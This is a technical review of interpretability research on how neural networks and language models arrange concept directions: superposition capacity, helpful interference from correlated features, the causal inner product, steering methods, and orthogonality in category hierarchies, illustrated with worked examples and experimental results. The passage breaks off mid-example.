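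A non-linear decoder can work with on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. It searches for the feature strengths with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activation. This requires solving an optimisation problem, whereas a neuron in the next layer can take a dot product in one step.

The k² is a worst-case figure, set by the rare combinations of active features in which all the interference has the same sign. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, instead considers one given combination of active features, with directions drawn at random. Positive and negative overlaps then largely cancel, so the interference grows like √k instead of k, and on the order of k log m dimensions suffice with high probability. The table gives, for both formulas, the number of dimensions that suffice to read 65,536 features with an error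 below 0.5, just enough to tell 0 from 1, with 99% probability and no other noise.

| Active features | Any combination (Garg and colleagues) | One given combination (Vompa) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,400 | 660 |
| 10 | 21,400 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 85,700 | 2,600 |

These numbers are sufficient, but a network might get by with fewer. Vompa's figure seems closer to what applies on ordinary inputs, but it depends on the assumption that the directions are unrelated to which features occur together, which is unlikely to hold for a network trained on real data.

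### Interference as noise

The standard account of how networks use this room is due to Elhage and colleagues, who gave the name superposition to the representation of more features than dimensions. They demonstrated it in a very small network. The network compresses a list of feature strengths x into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is both the writing direction and the reading direction of one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a vector of adjustable offsets. In the basic version, each feature is zero most of the time, independently of the others. The features differ in importance, which is how much an error in them counts during training.

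When a network has two dimensions for five features, how many it stores and how it arranges them depend on how often the features are zero. When they are usually active, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each is zero 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it stores all five as vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

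Opposite vectors work because the ReLU removes negative readings. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and only the first is active, with strength 0.8. The readings are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns the second into 0, which is correct. If the second feature is also active, with strength 0.5, the readings become 0.3 and −0.3, and both reconstructions are wrong. Features are active together less often when sparsity is higher. With five independent features, two or more are active in 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity and in 8% at 90%.

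A network that arranges features in a pentagon needs a negative offset as well as a ReLU to remove interference. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, so an active feature produces a false positive reading of 0.31 for each neighbour. An offset of −0.31 removes these false readings, but also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69 unless the network lengthens its vectors. Offsets and ReLUs do not change the capacity result much. Garg and colleagues prove that their lower bound still holds with them for features that are either present or absent.

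In this picture, interference is noise. The network keeps it small by spreading directions apart, then filters out what remains. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron, though they say it is very unclear how far their small models generalise. If real networks do work this way, overlap between concepts is a by-product of compression and carries no information about the concepts.

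### When interference helps

Real features are not independent, and for correlated ones the picture of interference as noise is incomplete. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, start from the same network and write out its reconstruction of one feature:

x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the feature's own contribution, and the sum is the interference. If the other features are unrelated to xᵢ, the sum can only disturb the reading, but if they tend to occur with xᵢ, the sum contains evidence about xᵢ.

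An example with three words shows how. Suppose that every text containing word A or word B also contains word C, and that A and B never appear together. The possible inputs, in the order A, B, C, are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). They all lie in a plane, so two dimensions can hold them without loss. A linear autoencoder (the same network without the ReLU) then learns the projection onto that plane, and its dot products are

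WᵀW = ⅓ × [[2, −1, 1], [−1, 2, 1], [1, 1, 2]]

When a text contains A and C, the reading of A is 2/3 from A plus 1/3 from C, which makes 1. The reading of B is −1/3 from A plus 1/3 from C, which makes 0. The vectors for A and C are 60 degrees apart, and their overlap helps make the reconstruction correct. If the vectors had to be orthogonal, the same two dimensions could represent only two of the three words.

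The general condition is that the covariance matrix of the features has a rank no greater than the number of dimensions. When it holds, the interference on each feature is exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, the part of the signal that the feature's own vector does not supply. Real data meet the condition only approximately, and the leftover variance produces errors, including false positives. A ReLU and a negative offset can still filter out the false positives, so the two mechanisms can work together.

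Weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of the weights, also pushes training towards overlap, because the penalty is smaller for shorter vectors. Filtering out interference requires vectors of length close to 1, so their squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features, which is 3 in the example. In the projection, the squared lengths add up to the number of dimensions, which is 2.

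The saving makes readings less accurate for unusual inputs. A text that contains only A gives readings of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for C, even though C is absent. Vompa illustrates the same problem with the phrase "Christmas in July". Overlap between "Christmas" and "December" helps to recover the usual combination, but understanding an unusual one may require reading each word separately from the words it usually appears with.

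### Ten thousand words of Wikipedia

To test the idea on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained the autoencoder on text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each sample is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones showing which of 10,000 frequent words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The features are the words, so the researchers know all of them in advance. They varied the number of dimensions and the strength of weight decay.

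With 200 dimensions, the learned word vectors formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. With 800 dimensions the clusters weakened, but they reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. This fits the argument about vector lengths, but the evidence is two-dimensional maps, which mainly preserve each point's nearest neighbours.

The months formed a circle in calendar order in a model with 1,000 dimensions. As with the word vectors built from co-occurrence counts, the circle comes from the text. January appears more often with December than with August, and the first two principal components of the raw month entries already show the circle. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, even though no two of their vectors were orthogonal. "Christmas" lies close to the months it occurs with, so the overlap with "December" raises the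 reading for "Christmas" in a text about winter, while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancel.

The network's reconstruction of some words depends almost entirely on context. When the input contained only "Beatles", the network reconstructed almost nothing. In real passages it recovered the word with an R² above 0.5, and in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles" the other words improved the reconstruction. In similar passages without the word, the negative offset and ReLU suppressed the false reading.

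Interference helped some words more than others. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder reached an R² of 0.5 for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder to reach it. More than half the vocabulary apparently stayed below that threshold with either decoder. Words that the network reconstructed very poorly, with an R² below 0.3, still clustered by meaning. A word's vector can therefore be close to those of related words even when the activation contains little information about that particular word.

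The arrangement of features depends as much on the number of dimensions as on the correlations. On artificial data with 12 features correlated in a circle, the network with a ReLU reproduced the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it made them all orthogonal. In the Wikipedia models, the months became nearly orthogonal as the number of dimensions grew, while Roman numerals were still arranged in order.

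Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and calendar circles with a second text collection and in a two-layer transformer trained to predict which words had already appeared. That task rewards remembering words, much like the autoencoder's. It is still unknown whether the mechanism dominates in a model trained to predict the next word.

Correlated features do not always get similar directions. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to report which of several classes had the most evidence. When inputs for two classes tended to be active together, the networks represented those classes in orthogonal directions. This is probably because a network has to keep the evidence for two active classes separate to compare them, whereas a network that only reconstructs its inputs can use one feature to infer the other. The pattern of correlation matters too. Elhage and colleagues also tested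 correlated pairs of features. When there are many pairs that are unrelated to one another, the variance is spread over too many directions for a low-rank solution to work. According to Prieto and colleagues, a linear solution would merge the two features in each pair into a single point.

### A vision model in which co-activation explains little

If co-occurrence shaped most of the geometry in large networks, features that are often active together should have similar directions. Fel, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. They fitted a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 dictionary entries to its 768-dimensional activations, using eight entries per token (usually an image patch). For pairs of entries, they compared the dot product of the two vectors with how strongly the entries were active together.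 The correlation was 0.28, so a linear relation accounts for about 8% of the variation.

Even this weak relation may come partly from the method. Fel and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder's strengths and vectors together have to reproduce the activations. Multiplying co-activation by dot product for each pair of entries, then summing over the whole dictionary, therefore gives a positive number. But the sum includes each entry paired with itself, so it does not determine how large the correlation between different entries must be.

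The dictionary was still far from a spread-out arrangement. Random vectors in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.036, and the Welch bound for 32,000 vectors is almost the same. Many more pairs of learned vectors than random ones had large cosines, and the learned vectors were concentrated in a small part of the space. The hundred entries most important for a given task, such as estimating depth, were more alike than random ones. Some pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions and represented opposite concepts, such as white and black shirts.

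The two studies are compatible, because co-activation means something different in each. Prieto and colleagues count words that appear within the same 20 lines or paragraphs, while Fel and colleagues count dictionary entries active on the same token. Two kinds of animal may appear in similar scenes, and so have similar directions, without ever appearing in the same patch. The sparse autoencoder may also weaken the relation between co-activation and similar directions. Only eight entries can be active per token, and a second entry that nearly duplicates the first adds little, so similar entries will seldom be active together.

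The theory of helpful interference links the dot products to the main components of the whole covariance matrix, and only where space is tight, so it doesn't predict a close match across all pairs either. The dictionary has about 512 million pairs, and a few thousand tightly organised groups would hardly affect a correlation computed over all of them. One way to test this would be to fit a sparse autoencoder to the Wikipedia models, where the true features are known, and repeat the comparison. Prieto and colleagues suggest using their setting as a benchmark of this kind.

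### Incidental and structural interference

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons why features share dimensions. Incidental interference arises between unrelated features that rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. A network can reuse the same dimensions for both, and interpretability researchers would like to undo this overlap. Structural interference reflects a relation between features, such as the order of the days of the week, so removing the overlap would destroy information.

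Their illustration places five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form an equilateral triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to it. The matrix F = WWᵀ shows this grouping directly, unlike a list of the five vectors, and relabeling the features does not change it. F multiplies every vector in the triangle's plane by 1.5 and every vector along the perpendicular axis by 2. Features in subspaces with different factors are orthogonal, so they cannot interfere.

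One can also calculate how much of a dimension each feature occupies, using a formula from Elhage and colleagues:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

A feature orthogonal to all others has D = 1. Here, "rock" has 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3 and "heads" has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The five values add up to 3, the number of dimensions, so the features use all the available space. Ivanov and colleagues prove that whenever this happens, each feature lies entirely within a part of the space that F stretches by a single factor. In 3,200 training runs of the small network from 2022, the total came close to the number of dimensions, but they have not checked whether it does in real models.

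The method describes a geometry but not why it arose. Elhage and colleagues' independent features also form triangles and opposite pairs, and a triangle of three unrelated features has the same F as rock, paper and scissors. Two separate triangles would also share the factor 1.5, so F alone would not distinguish them. Classifying an overlap as incidental or structural requires further evidence, such as how often the features occur together.

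The overlap between feature vectors can carry information even when the features are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say in which compass direction one American city lies from another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data. The city vectors still encoded where the cities are. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98, which would have been impossible if the city vectors were mutually orthogonal. Keeping only the part of the vectors that encodes coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, whereas removing that part lowered it to 22%.

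## Concepts that can vary freely: causal separability

If most of the French texts in a collection are about men, language and gender are correlated in that collection, but a writer can still produce a French sentence about a woman. Park and colleagues base their account of concept directions on this freedom to vary the two concepts independently, and use it to decide which directions should count as orthogonal.

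### Concepts as pairs of words

In their framework, a concept is a property that the context influences and that in turn influences the next word. They specify a concept with two values, such as male⇒female, by listing pairs of words that differ only in that property, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". They call these counterfactual pairs because each word is what the output would have been if the concept had taken its other value.

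Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Male⇒female and English⇒French meet this condition, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian do not, because a word cannot be French in the first contrast and English in the second.

Causal separability does not depend on how often the combinations occur, so separable concepts can have high mutual information in text. A probe for gender trained on the mostly male French collection might partly learn to detect French. But "roi" and "reine" are both French words, so a direction built from such pairs does not pick up the correlation between gender and language.

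Each concept has two directions at the last layer, where λ is the context's activation and γ(y) is the vector for a possible next word y. The reading direction γ̄_W of a concept W is the common direction of differences such as γ("queen") − γ("king"), whose dot product with λ gives log-odds. The writing direction λ̄_W is the common direction of differences between contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". These change the odds for W but not for any concept separable from it. Park and colleagues prove that

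λ̄_W · γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W · γ̄_Z = 0

for every concept Z that is causally separable from W. This is the same condition that avoids crosstalk when writing directions overlap, and it puts no restriction on the angle between γ̄_W and γ̄_Z.

### Why the outputs do not fix the angles

As in Cain's image classifiers, a change of coordinates at a language model's last layer can change angles without changing the outputs. If every word vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix A and every context activation by (A⁻¹)ᵀ, the two matrices cancel in the dot product λ · γ(y), so every next-word probability stays the same. Suppose the reading directions for gender and language are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. The new directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.71.

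The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions. A trained model still has one particular set of weights, and its starting point and optimiser may make some coordinates more likely than others. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles are facts about those weights, but argue that a more general conclusion requires showing that the same angles appear across training runs.

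### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Every inner product has the form ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length, and the ordinary dot product is the case M = I. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if

γ̄_Wᵀ M γ̄_Z = 0 for all causally separable W and Z

Orthogonality between separable concepts is therefore a requirement here, not a discovery. The benefit is a theorem that connects reading with writing. It assumes that a causal inner product exists. It also assumes that every concept W has d − 1 partners, each separable from W, whose reading directions together with γ̄_W span the whole d-dimensional space. Then, up to a positive factor,

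λ̄_W = Mγ̄_W

The theorem holds because Mγ̄_W and the writing direction both have a positive dot product with γ̄_W and a zero dot product with every partner's reading direction. The d − 1 zeros restrict both vectors to the same line, and the positive dot product fixes which way along it they point. In the coordinates given by A = M^(1/2), the reading and writing directions coincide, which is why Park and colleagues describe the theorem as unifying them. The theorem is useful in practice because pairs of words are much easier to collect than pairs of contexts that differ in one concept only.

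The assumptions are demanding, since each concept in a model with 4,096 dimensions needs 4,095 suitable partners. In addition, at most 4,096 mutually separable concepts can be exactly orthogonal under any inner product. If the model represents more than 4,096 such concepts in superposition, there is no exact causal inner product, and at best an approximate one.

### Estimating it from the vocabulary

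Finding M directly would require knowing the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the readings λ̄_W · γ and λ̄_Z · γ are uncorrelated whenever W and Z are separable. They state the assumption as independence, but their proof needs only zero correlation. For example, knowing that a randomly drawn word is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The draw is as likely to pick a rare word as "the", so correlations in running text do not matter.

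Substituting λ̄ = Mγ̄ into this assumption gives γ̄_Wᵀ M Cov(γ) M γ̄_Z = 0. If M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, this becomes the definition of a causal inner product, which suggests the estimate

⟨a, b⟩_C = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

It amounts to whitening the word vectors. The assumption also allows other choices, because it leaves one positive number per dimension undetermined. Park and colleagues set all these numbers to one and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so.

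A vocabulary of four words shows how the estimate works. Let "king" be (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (1, 1) and "reine" (2, 1). The step for gender is (1, 0) and the step for language is (1, 1), 45 degrees apart. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

Cov(γ) = [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]], Cov(γ)⁻¹ = [[4, −4], [−4, 8]]

Multiplying the inverse by the language step gives (0, 4), whose dot product with (1, 0) is zero, so the two concepts are orthogonal under the estimate. The writing direction for gender is (4, −4). Adding it to an activation raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but does not change those of "roi" over "king". Adding the reading direction (1, 0) would raise both.

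The result depends on how balanced the vocabulary is. If the vocabulary includes a second feminine French word with the same vector as "reine", gender and language have a correlation of 0.17 across the five words, and the cosine under the estimate becomes −0.17. The concepts are as separable as before, but the assumption about random words no longer holds.

### Tests on 27 concepts

Park and colleagues tested the estimate on LLaMA-2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. Their 27 concepts included verb forms, plurals, capitalisation and languages, with between 4 and 63 word pairs each. Every word had to be a single token, which ruled out words such as "princess" that the model splits in two. For each pair, they computed the concept's direction from the remaining pairs and checked whether the omitted pair pointed the same way. The pairs aligned with the direction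 much better than random word pairs did for every concept except thing⇒part, as in "bus" and "seats".

Most concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product. The larger overlaps were mostly between related concepts, such as two verb forms or two language contrasts. Capitalisation overlapped with every language contrast except French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules while German capitalises all nouns.

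Ordinary angles did almost as well as the causal inner product in LLaMA-2, where most separable concepts were already nearly orthogonal under the plain dot product. However, frequent⇒infrequent ("bad" and "terrible") had high cosines with many of them, and the causal inner product reduced these. The difference was much clearer in Google's Gemma 2B, where the causal inner product still reflected meaning but ordinary angles did not. Similarly, *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on word vectors without whitening found no coherent features.

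Values near zero are weak evidence on their own, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this orthogonality occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not. Park and colleagues also checked that readings of separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, but this adds little. With λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, the covariance of two readings is γ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_Z, which is the inner product they had already measured.

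For the steering test, they took 15 contexts in which "king" was the most likely next word, such as "Long live the", and added α times the writing direction for male⇒female. This raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but hardly changed those of "King" over "king". At the last layer, the second change equals

α λ̄_W · (γ("King") − γ("king"))

which does not involve the context. The 15 contexts therefore repeat one test of the word vectors. The separation was not perfect either. After "Long live the", the model at first ranked "Queen" above "queen", but at α = 0.2 the order was reversed, although a change of gender should not affect capitalisation.

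*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested the estimate on the task of transferring concept directions from one language to another by rotating one set of representations onto the other. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the word-vector covariance before rotating beat rotation alone in 50.3% of comparisons. Whitening with a covariance that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors did so in 51.0%. The estimate therefore did not help with this task, but the test did not measure whether separable concepts are orthogonal.

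Another of their findings fits the theorem better. In all 17 models, concept directions computed from activations lay mostly along directions in which the word vectors vary little, and in 13 models they did so more than random directions. Differences between word vectors, tested in four models, instead tended toward directions of high variance. The formula λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ would produce such a shift, since multiplying by the inverse covariance enlarges the low-variance components most.

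### Constant log-odds, changing probabilities

Even perfect separation in this framework preserves only the odds within a pair such as "King" and "king". Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" a probability of 0.6, "mother" 0.1 and "friend" 0.3. If steering multiplies the odds of "mother" over "father" by six by raising only the score of "mother", the probabilities become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. "Friend" loses a third of its probability, although it is unrelated to the change of gender. Under the stricter condition in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026), steering must leave the probability of every separable attribute unchanged.

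Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, try to control the probabilities directly. Their method, dual steering, converts a probe direction β into a small step Δλ by solving

Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ

where ε sets the size of the step. Like the causal inner product, this uses an inverse covariance to turn a reading direction into a writing direction. But it weights words by their current probabilities instead of equally, so the method recomputes the covariance after every step. If the model is almost certain of the next word, the matrix is nearly singular, and they add a small constant to its diagonal.

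They prove that, among all changes that reach a given probe reading, dual steering alters the output distribution least in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the probe is exact and the concept's probabilities factor out from the rest, it also best preserves the distribution over everything else. In Gemma-3-4B and the image–text model MetaCLIP-2, dual steering disturbed other outputs less than adding the probe direction did. They did not compare it with steering through the causal inner product, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from recomputing the covariance.

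### Eight languages

Language is a harder test than gender or capitalisation, because languages resemble one another to different degrees. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the estimate to the 28 bilingual contrasts among English, German, Dutch, Swedish, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and to three non-linguistic concepts. They used single-token translations as counterfactual pairs and tested Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B.

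Most contrasts had a consistent direction, though a weaker one for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish. Of the 378 pairs of contrasts, 210 involve four different languages, and most of these were nearly orthogonal. The departures from orthogonality followed linguistic similarity. Because whitening in a high-dimensional space can make even unrelated directions nearly orthogonal, Marinov and colleagues give more weight to these departures than to the values near zero. However, they compare the departures with linguistic similarity only qualitatively.

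Strictly speaking, causal separability does not predict this orthogonality. A single word cannot have one value on English⇒French and another on German⇒Spanish, because it belongs to only one language. Equal spacing would explain the pattern instead. If a, b, c and d are the positions of four languages, then under any inner product

⟨a − b, c − d⟩ = ½ (‖a − d‖² + ‖b − c‖² − ‖a − c‖² − ‖b − d‖²)

If all the distances are equal, this expression is zero, while two contrasts that share a language have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5. If English is closer to German than to Spanish, and French is closer to Spanish than to German, the expression is positive for English⇒French and German⇒Spanish. Unequal distances between languages could therefore produce overlaps that follow language families.

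The overlap also appeared when the models processed ordinary text. Passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia gave different readings along contrasts involving either language and, less clearly, along Italian⇒Portuguese. A monitor that reads one contrast may therefore respond to related languages outside that contrast.

Steering the models by adding a contrast's writing direction shifted the log-odds between translated words as expected, and more so at higher strengths, but had only a limited effect on generated text. That effect depended heavily on the context and on how the tokenizer splits words. One reason may be that the theorem concerns a single choice between two complete words, whereas generating a sentence requires many successive choices, often among fragments of words. All eight languages are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, so the results may not carry over to less closely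 related languages.

### Concepts without suitable word pairs

Many concepts have no counterfactual words. "The earth is flat" is false, but no single word makes it so, and no list of word pairs expresses truthfulness. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) raises this objection and also objects that a word pair can express several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in first letter and in rank in a deck of cards.

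Averaging over pairs partly solves the second problem. "Actor" and "actress" differ in gender but not as playing cards, so accidental differences like the latter tend to cancel. A difference that most pairs share, such as one word being rarer than the other, remains in the average. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal".

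Nguyen and Leng replace word pairs with pairs of prompts, such as a question with a true answer and the same question with a false one. They subtract the activations of each pair and rescale the difference to length one, which gives unit vectors x₁, …, x_k. They then assume that these vectors scatter around the concept's true direction μ with a density proportional to exp(κ μ · x), known as the von Mises–Fisher distribution, where κ describes how tightly they cluster. The log-likelihood is

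κ μ · (x₁ + … + x_k) + terms without μ

and is largest when μ points along the sum. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore the difference of means with one modification: every pair counts equally, however long its difference.

One can measure the lengths directly or after multiplying by Cov(γ)^(1/2) to match the causal inner product. In LLaMA-2 chat models the two methods gave very similar directions, because the word vectors vary by similar amounts in all directions. This is probably also why ordinary angles worked well in LLaMA-2, so a Gemma model would have been a more informative test.

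With six pairs of true and false answers, the method chose the correct answer to 62.3% of questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark, averaged over three model sizes. A direction from principal component analysis scored 60.7%. For steering, Nguyen and Leng again used gender, capitalisation and French⇒Spanish, with single words as prompts, and their directions shifted the log-odds as intended. The principal components shifted gender and capitalisation the wrong way, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so this is weak evidence about their quality.

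The extension applies to truthfulness only because it drops the guarantee that made the original framework attractive. Nguyen and Leng define a concept as any unit vector in an idealised space, without reference to the concepts that can vary independently of it. If the true answers are also longer or more cautious than the false ones, the estimate includes length or caution, just as the difference of means includes any concept that accompanies its target. The steering experiments could not reveal this problem for truthfulness, because they tested only concepts that have word pairs.

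### Inner layers

Park and colleagues do not address inner layers, where most probing and steering take place. Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors that the model compares with its final activation. An inner activation may have the same number of dimensions, but further layers transform it before that comparison, so the theorem does not justify using Cov(γ) at inner layers.

Some researchers whiten with each layer's own activations instead. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) does this with activations from 600 prompts, and the cosine between its two directions falls from 0.47 at the first layer to −0.20 at layer 28. These cosines reflect how activations vary over the chosen prompts, and no theorem connects them with separability. A covariance matrix from 600 samples has rank at most 599, so in a model with thousands of dimensions, the small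 constant that the method adds to the diagonal sets the scale in most directions.

Whether angles have a fixed meaning can also depend on where in a layer one measures them. In attention, which moves information between tokens, a transformer takes the dot product of a "query" vector from one token and a "key" vector from another. Yao and colleagues point out that one can multiply all the queries by an invertible matrix and cancel the effect by changing the keys to match, so the model's behaviour does not determine the cosines between keys. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which rules out some of these changes but still allows others that alter the cosines. None of these changes affects the residual stream, so this argument does not count against measuring angles there.

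*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes a method that finds a reading direction for an output concept at an inner activation h. The method measures the concept by the total probability of words that express it. The gradient of that probability with respect to h is the reading direction, which is valid for small changes to h. Because the later layers are non-linear, the direction can vary between inputs, and so can the angle between two concepts' directions.

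## Categories and subcategories: orthogonality in a hierarchy

Gender and language can take any combination of values, but "animal" and "mammal" cannot, because every mammal is an animal. Causal separability therefore gives no reason to expect the vectors for a category and its subcategory to be perpendicular. Park and colleagues argue that these vectors should overlap, and that the difference between them should be orthogonal to the category vector. In this example, the difference represents whatever distinguishes mammals from animals in general.

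A small example shows the arrangement:

animal = (2, 0, 0), mammal = (2, 1, 0), bird = (2, 0, 1)

Mammal and bird have a cosine similarity of 4/5 = 0.8. This overlap looks like heavy entanglement, but it comes entirely from the part they share with "animal". The differences mammal − animal = (0, 1, 0) and bird − animal = (0, 0, 1) are both perpendicular to animal and, in this example, to each other.

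### Why the difference should be orthogonal

Adding a vector for "animal" to a model's final activation should make animal words more likely, but it should not make "dog" more likely relative to "parrot". If it did, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". Park and colleagues therefore require that adding the vector not change the relative probabilities of words within the category or affect any causally separable concept.

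Let g(y) be the vector for word y after whitening with the vocabulary's covariance, their estimate of the causal inner product. Adding v to the activation changes the log-odds between two words by v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)). The requirement thus means that v · g(y) is the same for every animal word. By the same reasoning it has a single value for all other words, and a suitable choice of origin makes that value zero. The reading that all animal words share can then serve to fix the vector's length, so that for any category w

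v_w · g(y) = ‖v_w‖² if y belongs to w, and 0 otherwise

Without a definite length, subtracting one concept from another would have no definite result.

The difference v_mammal − v_animal shifts the odds between mammals and the remaining animals, without affecting the odds within either group. This contrast lies wholly inside "animal", so adding v_animal must not change it. Because reading and writing directions coincide under the causal inner product, that requires

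v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0

The example satisfies these conditions if mammal words have the vector (2, 1, −4), bird words (2, −4, 1) and plant words (0, 0, 0). Adding the animal vector raises the scores of mammal and bird words by 4 each, so the odds between them stay the same. Adding the mammal vector raises the scores of mammal words by 5 and doesn't change those of bird words.

The theorem extends to longer chains, so dog − mammal is perpendicular to mammal − animal. It also covers pairs of contrasts, such as plant⇒animal and mammal⇒bird. Rearranging the equation gives v_animal · v_mammal = ‖v_animal‖², so the cosine between a category and its subcategory equals the category vector's length divided by the subcategory vector's length. The subcategory must therefore have the longer vector, and their cosine must be positive.

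### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges the meanings of English words in a hierarchy. They kept 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that each had at least 50 words in Gemma 2B's vocabulary. Each category includes the words of all its subcategories, so "dog" counts as both a mammal and an animal.

They estimated the vectors with a variant of linear discriminant analysis. It looks for a direction along which the category's words have a high average reading that varies little from word to word:

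v̂_w ∝ Cov(g_w)⁻¹ E[g_w]

Here g_w is the vector of a random word from the category, and the length of the category's vector is the average projection of g_w onto v̂_w. To check that such vectors exist, Park and colleagues estimated each one from 70% of a category's words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. The theory predicts a normalized projection of 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers randomly reassigned vectors to words, the average for held-out members also fell to about 0.

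The cosine between a parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to zero across the noun hierarchy. Results were similar for verbs and for a second model, LLaMA-3-8B. When Park and colleagues centred the word vectors without whitening them, the orthogonality disappeared.

They also tested three interventions, each adding a unit-length contrast between two categories, and measured the change in log-odds for pairs of words. The figures are means and standard deviations over all pairs.

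| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Contrast inside one category | Change in the inner contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

Moving from plant to animal strongly changes the contrast between plants and animals but leaves the average balance between mammals and reptiles almost unchanged. However, the theorem requires zero change for every pair of words, not just on average. A shift of one standard deviation (1.22) multiplies the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile by about 3.4.

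Whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction, so a random unit vector would change the log-odds between two random words by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The result for mammals and reptiles is close to this, so the plant⇒animal direction has no systematic effect on the contrast between them, but it changes the log-odds for individual pairs nearly as much as a random direction would. The experiment used vectors estimated from all the words in each category, so the large changes in the second column were not measured on unseen words.

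### Orthogonality among nonsense categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that these results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". It applies the original method to material that should not show the pattern.

In one test, words for joy had almost no component along the vector for sadness, although one might expect opposite emotions to have vectors pointing in opposite directions. The plot looked much like the one for animals. Categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus", were also orthogonal, as were categories built on random output vectors from an untrained matrix.

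The objection also applies to a second claim by Park and colleagues, that alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish form a simplex (a triangle for three alternatives, a tetrahedron for four). The nonsense categories formed simplices too. Any three points not on one line form a triangle, and in a space with thousands of dimensions a few points will almost always form a simplex.

Whitening can produce the hierarchical orthogonality by itself, as a made-up hierarchy shows. Take six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Whitening can make their vectors perpendicular, with length 1. Now declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a is the only "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its members, then

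blegg = (a + b + c)/3, lant = a

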